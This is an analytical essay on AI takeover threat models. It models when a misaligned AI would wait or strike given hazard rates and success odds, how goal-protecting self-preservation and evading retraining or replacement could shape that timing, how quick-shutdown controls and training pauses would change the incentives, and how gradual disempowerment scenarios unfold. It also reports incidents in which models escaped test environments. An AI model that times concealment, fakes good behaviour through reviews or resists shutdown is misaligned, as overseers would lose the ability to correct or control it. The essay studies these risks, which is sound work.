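*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distinguishes two abilities that change a system's incentives. One is taking what it wants by force, and the other is resisting people who try to shut it down or change its goals. A system might gain them years apart. If it could already resist shutdown but couldn't yet overpower everyone, it would lose little by waiting, so it might wait longer than a weaker system would.

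A misaligned AI can behave well for a long time without waiting for a chance to take over. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful and earning money, until it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It has nothing to hide before that realisation, so its waiting time starts only then, and is zero if it is already strong enough to act.

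### When waiting pays

Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt at time t succeeds, and let h be the hazard rate, the monthly chance of losing the opportunity to retraining, replacement, discovery or a rival system. If h stays the same, the chance of success from a plan to wait t months is:

(1 − h)ᵗ × p(t)

Waiting improves the system's prospects as long as p's proportional growth rate, p′/p, is greater than h. A rise of two percentage points is proportional growth of a tenth if p starts at 20%, but only a fortieth if it starts at 80%.

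Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 20% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If the system has a 5% chance each month of losing its opportunity, it has a 54% chance of still having it after twelve months. If the monthly chance is 12%, that falls to 22%.

5% hazard: 0.54 × 60% = 32%, so the system waits

12% hazard: 0.22 × 60% = 13%, so it acts now

Attempting a takeover today and waiting a year are equally good choices for the system if the hazard is about 8.7% a month. A modest error in its estimate of the hazard could therefore change which one it chooses.

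The next table extends the example to five years, assuming p reaches 80% after two years, 90% after three, 95% after four and 97% after five. Each entry is the system's overall chance of success if it commits to waiting that long.

| Planned wait | p at the end | h = 12% | h = 5% | h = 1% | h = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 60% | 13% | 32% | 53% | 59% |
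| 2 years | 80% | 4% | 23% | 63% | 76% |
| 3 years | 90% | 1% | 14% | 63% | 84% |
| 4 years | 95% | Under 1% | 8% | 59% | 86% |
| 5 years | 97% | Under 1% | 4% | 53% | 86% |

Of these options, the best is not to wait at all if the hazard is 12%, to wait one year if it is 5%, two or three years if it is 1%, and about four years if it is 0.2%. Since p can't exceed 100%, its proportional growth must eventually slow, and then even a small hazard is enough to make further waiting not worthwhile. A system that waits for the last few percentage points must be very confident that nobody can stop it.

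The month-by-month rule can give the wrong answer when p grows in jumps, because the system has to compare acting now with acting at the best later date, not just a month later. If p stayed at 20% for eleven months and then jumped to 60%, the system would gain nothing by waiting just one more month in the early months, but at a 5% hazard it should still wait out the year.

OpenAI's procedures could produce jumps of this kind, because its models must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's rules, says that a model in staff use can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Suppose passing a review would raise a hostile model's chance of taking over from 2% to 10%, and the model had a 30% chance of failing the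 review. Behaving well until the review would give it a 7% chance of taking over, compared with 2% if it acted at once.

The calculation also assumes that an AI whose attempt fails loses only its chance at a takeover. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that an AI could also pursue its goals through trade, by gaining legal rights or by persuading people. Its arguments might even keep their influence after it was deleted. If peaceful methods would get the AI a quarter of what a takeover would, and a failed attempt would make it lose that quarter, then an attempt with a 20% chance of success isn't worth making. The system facing a 12% hazard would bargain instead, and might never attempt a takeover.

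### Caring less about later outcomes

A system may also value an outcome less because it comes later. If each month's delay reduces the value by a fraction d, the discount works almost exactly like extra hazard, and waiting pays only while p grows faster than h and d combined. With a 5% hazard and a 5% monthly discount, the one-year wait in the example is worth:

0.54 × 0.54 × 60% ≈ 17.5%

That is less than the 20% from acting now, so the system no longer waits. A discount of about 4% a month is enough to change its decision.

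Making AI systems impatient wouldn't necessarily make them safer. An impatient system would be less likely to succeed at a takeover, but it would also try sooner. A very impatient system might have no motive to try, because most of the benefits of a takeover come long after it.

People face a similar problem in deciding when to build superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Waiting lets safety research progress, but people who might have benefited die in the meantime. His models, which also include discounting, often favour accepting a high risk of catastrophe over a long delay. This result depends heavily on his choice to consider only the interests of people alive today.

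### Whether replacement forces haste

*Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that a system might attempt a takeover early because it could otherwise lose its goals. In the post's example, an AI understands that it is in training and has learned to earn high rewards while pursuing a goal that is meaningless to people. More training might replace that goal with another equally meaningless one, which would be a disaster for the AI even though developers would hardly notice the change. Developers might also correct its goals deliberately, or abandon the model because a better one had appeared or the board had fired the chief executive.

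If these dangers are large, the system has to act as soon as it has an acceptable chance of success. The post calls the first system in this position the "minimum viable takeover AI". Such a system might be worse than people at many mental tasks and far better at others, with odd weaknesses like those of present language models. Its attempt would come earlier than in the usual story, and people would have a better chance of defeating it.

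The AI could avoid this in several ways. Training might leave its goal unchanged, because a system that already does whatever earns reward behaves the same whatever its goal is. The post casts doubt on this, since nothing in training would preserve a goal that has no effect on reward. The system might instead learn to protect its goal from training, which researchers call "gradient hacking" and some of them think is extremely difficult. This would let it wait, unless it became able to attempt a takeover first, in which case it would still have to hurry.

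A system might also accept some change in its goals. The post suggests that the system would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against how much waiting would improve its chances. In the example with a 5% hazard, waiting gives a 32% chance of success, compared with 20% for acting now.

20 ÷ 32.4 ≈ 0.62

The system should wait if it expects its goals a year from now to be worth at least 62% as much to it as its present goals. But it may have trouble keeping to this limit. The post compares the problem to a thought experiment in which Gandhi takes pills that each make him slightly more willing to commit murder. After several pills, he minds the next one less than he would have at the start. An AI that meant to accept only small changes to its goals could likewise end up with very different ones.

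Replacement also matters less to a system if its successor shares its goals. Bostrom suggests that an AI might then be indifferent to being shut down, and might even break down in a reassuring way so that engineers would trust the next model more. If the hazard is 12% a month, all from replacement, but half of all successors have the same goals and the same chance of success, the effective hazard falls to 6% a month.

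0.94¹² × 60% ≈ 29%

Waiting is now better than acting for a misaligned system, but an individual model gains much less from waiting when companies improve AI mainly by training new models. A model that stays unchanged gets stronger only as people give it more computing power, access and trust. Most of the growth in the chance of a successful takeover goes to its successors, so the original model has little reason to wait unless their goals resemble its own.

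Commenters under the post debated whether real systems would reason this way. One thought AI systems were very unlikely to have fixed goals, in which case they wouldn't rebel to protect them and would be less likely to want the whole universe. Another expected the first capable systems to vary, with some breaking out too early and others waiting too long. A third replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. The response was that a system that deals competently with the world might not be as competent at dealing with its own future goals, which training may never have tested.

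Variation among systems would probably help people. If ten misaligned systems each had an independent 10% chance of acting too soon, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did. People might then see a failed attempt before a successful one, although they would still have to recognise it and respond. The post leaves open what would happen next. A failed attempt would make people more watchful, raising h for later systems and lowering their p, but those systems could also learn from the mistake.

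### Why Consensus-1 waits and U3 hurries

The systems in the two dated scenarios are at opposite ends of this calculation. In *AI 2027*, the AI faces almost no danger after December 2027, so it can build factories for thirty months before it kills anyone.

Suppose waiting the extra thirty months raised an AI's chance of success from 95% to 99%. The wait would be worthwhile only if the total chance of losing control during those months was below about 4%, or 0.14% a month. An AI that advises both governments and has no independent rival might face a risk that small, but one that still had to worry about an election, a suspicious general or a new competitor probably wouldn't. An AI would accept a much larger risk if killing people early would leave it without electricity, because its chance of success before the factories are ready would be close to zero.

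In *AI 2027*, one system also passes its goals to the next, which continues the wait, so no single model has to last for the whole period.

U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, behaves well for only a few months after developing its hidden goals. Its rivals are catching up, so its chance of winning would fall if it delayed. A system in that position has no reason to wait, even if waiting carries no other risk.

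### How long leading models stay in use

Nobody has measured p or h for any AI system. Researchers don't know of a system that is waiting to take over, and they have no agreed way to estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed. But companies publish when they release and withdraw models, which gives some idea of how often they replace them. The table lists six well-known models that OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew in 2025 and early 2026.

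| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025, for developers | Under 5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026, from ChatGPT | 6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026, from ChatGPT | 21 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |

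The models from 2025 seem to have been in service for less time, but the list makes the difference look larger than it is, because a 2025 model that stayed in service for eighteen months could not have been withdrawn by February 2026.

If models disappeared at random, a model with an average life of twelve months would have about an 8% chance of disappearing each month. The monthly chance would be 20% for an average life of five months and about 4.5% for twenty-two months. In the invented example, waiting and acting at once are equally good at 8.7% a month, so a system would do better to act at once at 20% and to wait at 4.5%.

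Models stay in use for longer than they remain the most capable. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after three months and with GPT-5.2 a month later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If only the strongest system could take over, a model may have one to four months before a newer one overtakes it, and rival companies could shorten that. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

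Companies usually announce a model's withdrawal in advance, however, so a model may face little risk of withdrawal for months and then a deadline. A misaligned model would have good reason to wait until shortly before that date, so the weeks between the announcement and the withdrawal may deserve more attention than the rest of its deployment.

Withdrawal isn't always final either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users complained, and removed it again six months later. A system could lower its own risk of being withdrawn by being popular. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stored model can't do anything, but a system that expected to be restored might have less reason to act before it was switched off.

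The dates also cover only public models. In most takeover scenarios, the dangerous system runs inside the company that built it, and outsiders don't know how long each internal version lasts. If internal models last about as long as public ones, a single model could wait a year or two at most. To wait longer, it would have to pass its goals on to a successor or gain enough influence over its developers to stop them from replacing it.

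### What the 2026 pauses change

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In July, one of its research models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. This included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest model it planned to release.

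On September 20, an AI agent working on a search task in training contacted an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within fifteen minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reported that the company also abandoned the training run permanently and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

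One agent's behaviour during an ordinary task was enough to end that run, which is the kind of loss that h measures for any hidden long-term goal in it. This risk is a problem for a patient system with many copies. If each of the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* had an independent one-in-a-million chance per month of giving the plan away, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 26% a month. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

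OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the controls that followed. The company monitors everything its frontier models produce in research and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to give the order, which accounted for most of the delay in September.

Quick shutdown mainly lowers the chance that an immediate attempt would succeed. Suppose it cut the present chance of success in the example from 20% to 5%, but the system still expected a 60% chance in a year, perhaps because it would be working outside the research environment by then. Waiting would then be worthwhile at any hazard up to about 19% a month, instead of 8.7%. The control would prevent an early attempt but encourage a longer wait, so people would need to use the time to find the system or correct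 its goals. A control that reduced the present and future chances in the same proportion would not change the choice between attempting a takeover now and waiting, though it might make peaceful methods more attractive than either.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to do it safely. The passage on Anthropic's own schedule, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic chose to delay it to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

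A delay like this has opposite effects on a system already in use. The system's replacement arrives later, which lowers h. But the system also has a reason to hurry, because researchers have more time to examine it and the next model is less likely to share any bad goals it has. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on later stages of training. If so, current models would still face retraining throughout the pause.

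The delay itself is too short to change most decisions. If the system in the example had to wait thirteen and a half months for its 60% chance instead of twelve, its overall chance at a 5% hazard would fall from 32% to 30%, and it would still wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates an even smaller effect on AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

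*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting fourteen days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In the model behind Lifland's estimates, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

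The waiting period may matter more than these figures suggest if a system is trying to shape its successor. Evaluators can test the system before it works on the successor's design, which gives them another chance to discover that it is misaligned before it has any influence. But the system could behave well for another fourteen days. A longer period would give evaluators more time, but it would help only if their tests could distinguish a system with good goals from one that merely behaves well.

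A long pause across the industry would change the calculation more. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a meeting in September 2026 about the idea of a voluntary pause joined by rival companies. If such a pause stopped a system's chances of success from improving, any hazard would make waiting pointless. A system with a 20% chance of success would then have to act, bargain or give up.

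This is a reason to pause before any system has a serious chance of success, because the pressure to act early would then lead to attempts that people could defeat. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, though to gain time for safety research and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the pause came later, people could lower the risk by withdrawing systems they had doubts about before announcing the pause.

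## Gradual loss of control that no system plans

Gradual loss of control involves no plan and therefore no waiting time. It can take years or decades, depending on how fast people adopt AI and how long they can still reverse that adoption.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano described such a process in 2019, in the first part of *What failure looks like*. He argues that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test many messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it can't use this method to help voters judge whether a candidate would make society better, because nobody can quickly measure who judged well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with winning votes than with informing voters.

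People therefore steer AI with measures that stand in for what they want. A city might judge its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Both figures improve when the police prevent crime, but also when they suppress complaints and hide their failures. Christiano expects companies that maximise profit to end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money had some effect on the world.

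Control then slips away in three stages:

1. People notice the abuses, choose better measures and ban the worst practices.
2. The system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it. They use AI for the repairs too, and that AI also works towards something measurable.
3. Large reforms fail because millions of AI systems, each pursuing a simple goal, work against them.

Christiano gives no dates for these stages. He thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while and the early signs look much like corporate lobbying. The essay's second part, in which some systems seek influence for themselves, can end much more suddenly. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, he described the point of no return by the amount of delegation, saying "the ship has sailed" once people have given their work to something like 100 billion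 AI employees. By then nobody has another way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

The second stage is the least certain because it assumes that AI exploits bad measures faster than it helps people find better ones. An AI that can find a loophole in a crime statistic might also be able to explain it to the city council. Christiano is pessimistic because he thinks exploiting a measure gives quick feedback and improving it doesn't, which is plausible but untested at this scale.

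### How the economy, culture and state stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because those systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI removes that need, the systems can drift away from what people want.

They begin with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that somebody needs, and farmers and baristas supply it to earn money themselves. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want.

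Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human checks may be slower than its competitors. A firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. Students and employers invest less in skills they think AI will soon have, so AI replaces people sooner.

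For most of this process, people may not feel that they are losing anything. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI activity pushes up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

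Culture has always needed people to spread it, which limited how harmful ideas could be, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so an idea might eventually spread without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, from other companies, now behave similarly with little prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so Sydney shows how such a loop could start, but not that it could continue without people.

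States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs obedient police. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on their taxes. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems staffed the police and army, a government would lose little by ignoring the public. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

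### How each change speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can harm one another just as well as they can correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and looser rules would then bring them more money to spend on influence.

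Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government that restricts manipulative AI content gains more power over what its citizens see and hear.

These changes happen at the same time, and the loss of control becomes irreversible when the last effective way to correct it fails. An economy might automate within ten years while people stay in control, as long as their governments can still change its rules.

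The process might also start before AI replaces many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, important decisions could start to drift from those values while people still hold every job, so employment figures would not show this stage.

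Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable of their own, but they note that societies can change radically within years, and they quote two other writers on timing. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the erosion of human values by competition might take a "relatively long" time. In 2024 Critch, who wrote the "Flash economy" scenario, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, and put four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. On those dates, extinction could follow the loss of control almost at once or up to twenty years later. He thinks the most likely route is the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, so it depends on the same disputed growth rates as the planned takeovers in which AI first builds a robot industry.

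David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. He estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values would be lost by 2100. The estimate does not cover how long the decline would take.

### Many causes at once

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if AI turns out very badly, the most likely reason is an accumulation of problems, which he calls a "hot mess" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). The year in the title stands for any year from 2030 to 2040. Barak compares the outcome to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of its participants had intended.

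In his illustration, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Their opposition slows data centre construction, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and keeps new models from the public, so only AI companies and security agencies can use the best ones. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

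No AI system plans any of this, and each decision has an understandable motive. Barak does not say how much time passes between the events, but several of them depend on public opinion, construction or government policy, so an AI that thinks faster would do little to speed them up. The story ends in a possible war between states, with people still giving the orders. That would be a disaster that AI helped to cause, but it would become a takeover only if AI systems ended up in control afterwards. Barak thinks that things will more likely than not go well.

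### Long processes and short-sighted systems

A loss of control can take decades even if no AI system plans beyond its ordinary task. Suppose one AI sets a supermarket's prices each day, another fills vacancies within a month, and a third drafts a ministry's budget for the coming year. If, after twenty years, millions of such systems make most important decisions, the process has lasted twenty times as long as the longest planning horizon among them. None of the systems has to hide anything or have a goal for the final outcome.

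Safeguards against a patient, hostile AI do little in this case. Tests for secret long-term goals would find none. Replacing a model can end a hostile system's plan, but the supermarket's next model would keep setting prices and would probably do it better. The owner can still switch it off, but somebody then has to do the work another way, and after twenty years few people may still know how.

If Barak is right, current AI systems already fit this scenario fairly well. He says they show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cut corners or ignore common-sense limits while doing a task, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If future systems stay like that, a planned takeover becomes less likely, but a gradual loss of control doesn't, because it doesn't require a hidden goal.

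### Whether to call it a takeover

Some definitions of a catastrophe include this process if it goes far enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines survivors as permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. People could remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Christiano's example of 100 billion AI workers meets both conditions, since the workers could block any attempt to remove them.

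Other writers distinguish gradual loss of control from takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. On this view, a takeover requires someone who gains control. If every AI system obeys its owner and none can choose where society goes, people have lost control, but it is strange to say that the systems have gained it, and perhaps nobody has it.

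The first answer fits better if takeover is defined by whether people can regain control, because their position is the same whether or not anyone planned it. But it applies only after the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. People have depended on electricity for a century and can still regulate it, so figures on how many people use AI can't show how close that point is.

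### How fast people take up AI

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for a slow process. It separates four stages: the invention of new AI methods, their development into products, the decision of a person or firm to use them, and their spread through society. The last stage may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. More capable AI can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much.

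In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". One historical example is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners redesigned the whole factory around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This matters for loss of control because courts, armies and power grids are among the places where people would most need to keep control.

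However, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. By July 2026, it had nearly a billion, according to Barak.

Both descriptions can be true, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Narayanan's slides cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The table shows how long that share would take to reach half of all work hours under two invented growth rates.

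| Share of work hours in 2024 | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | About 4 years | About 12 years |
| 0.5% | About 7 years | About 20 years |

Actual growth would probably slow before reaching half, as the easiest uses ran out. Hours of use are also a poor measure of who makes the decisions. A lawyer who spends all day with an AI may still make every important choice. A company that lets an AI approve its loans has delegated a great deal, even if its staff spend hardly any time using it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

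Institutions can also speed up adoption. Fortune (2025) describes how India introduced Aadhaar, its national biometric identity system. The technology wasn't new, but a public authority set standards and took responsibility for checking identities, so individuals didn't have to judge the technology's reliability themselves. The payment system built on Aadhaar now handles roughly 20 billion transactions a month. If governments certified AI systems similarly, the slow last stage could be much shorter.

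*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Electric motors, for example, never competed with factory managers. Even a slow transition to AI could lead to an outcome that no earlier transition did.

### Forecasts for 2100 and for the next thousand years

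Disagreement about pace explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results, and the table gives each group's median answers.

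| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's figure for 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics', but over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree. This is partly because the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being, which the question about 2100 left out. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, it would come to about 3% per century, or 25 times their figure for an existential catastrophe by 2100. So they either expect most of the danger to come later or have much milder harms in mind.

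The last two rows are the most relevant to how long a loss of control would take. Both groups expect very capable AI this century. The worried group thinks AI will be the main force in the world by 2045, while the sceptics think this will happen at least 350 years after they expect very capable AI to exist. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long list of tasks would still require people. The institute says it still can't fully explain the gap.

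The study had a small sample of 22 people, and staff at its funder and members of the effective altruism community suggested the worried participants. The debate also changed few minds, and the subtitle of the study's journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to the limits of such collaboration. The sceptics' estimates began at 0.10% and the worried group's at 25%.

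Later results give some reason to doubt the slower dates. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the institute's forecasting tournament found in September 2025 that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. That counts against their forecasts of what AI can do, but their date of 2450 depends more on how society responds, which benchmarks don't measure.

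### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

A process that takes decades should give people many chances to stop it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies, regulators and voters can therefore intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects, even if AI begins to improve itself.

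In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, adds that the gradual scenarios describe changes that reinforce each other but leave out most of the resistance one would expect. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their work, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects the next protesters to include many skilled professionals who know how to organise. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time. Resistance might build up over years or decades and then break out suddenly.

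The historical examples only partly support this, since Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A revolt also has a better chance before AI systems replace the human police and soldiers who could refuse to suppress it. After that, the same public anger may achieve nothing.

People must also notice the loss of control early enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small reductions in human control until they have given up their authority. It suggests tracking changes over long periods, but researchers first need to define clearly what to track.

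Even people who notice the loss of control may lose too much by acting alone. In *What failure looks like*, countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that the states whose citizens have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. How quickly a cautious country falls behind depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the cautious one grows by 3% a year.

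rival grows 8% a year: 1.6 times as large after 10 years, 2.6 times after 20

rival grows 25% a year: 6.9 times as large after 10 years

If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the cautious country remains a serious power for decades and has time to persuade others, but if growth is fast, it has only a few years. The country therefore loses the most from restraint when fast growth makes restraint most urgent.

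An agreement among all the main competitors would remove much of the penalty. Kulveit and colleagues support international coordination, along with taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is real and says he knows of no good solution.

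Barak doubts that a pause in AI development would automatically help society adapt. Governments reacted to Covid within weeks but have been slow on climate change for decades. He worries that AI may be more like climate change, because its risks are spread out and politically contested, and may grow gradually before suddenly accelerating.

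## Institutions handed over to AI systems

Institutions can also give AI systems power deliberately, through a contract, a regulation or a military order. An AI has authority if its decisions take effect unless somebody steps in, and only a task if a person must approve its work before it takes effect. For example, a tax office delegates a task when it lets an AI draft letters to taxpayers, and authority when it lets the AI set their tax bills.

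Three scenarios published between 2019 and 2022 describe institutions that hand authority to AI systems and later can't take it back. They differ most in whether the systems must keep a hidden aim for years or only need to do their jobs.

### Automated companies that trade with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario called the "production web", which begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The managers find that the software can direct their staff, and companies that use it less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, property, raw materials and utilities start trading with one another and with factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this network can run without input from anyone outside it. Within a few years, most of its companies replace all their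 human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

The usual checks on companies stop working. Banks are too slow for the network, so it switches to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Lawsuits fail because courts judge competition cases by the effect on consumers, who have plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Humanity dies out later, as industry uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

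Critch varies the details to show that they hardly affect the outcome. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do. Banks might automate too, and governments might demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In this version, officials can't shut the network down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting or closing one company would likewise change little if competition pushed all the others the same way.

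The slow versions require misaligned systems, but the systems don't have to be deceitful, and no company needs a secret plan. Competition alone doesn't explain the ending, because an automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could trade in the same network just as efficiently. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are whatever their training happened to produce, and nobody can tell what they are.

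In the fast version, "Flash economy", the handover takes about a year. On day 1, a company releases free software for building automated trading organisations. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that pressure companies to do business with them. The organisations also give many homeowners free cars or yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

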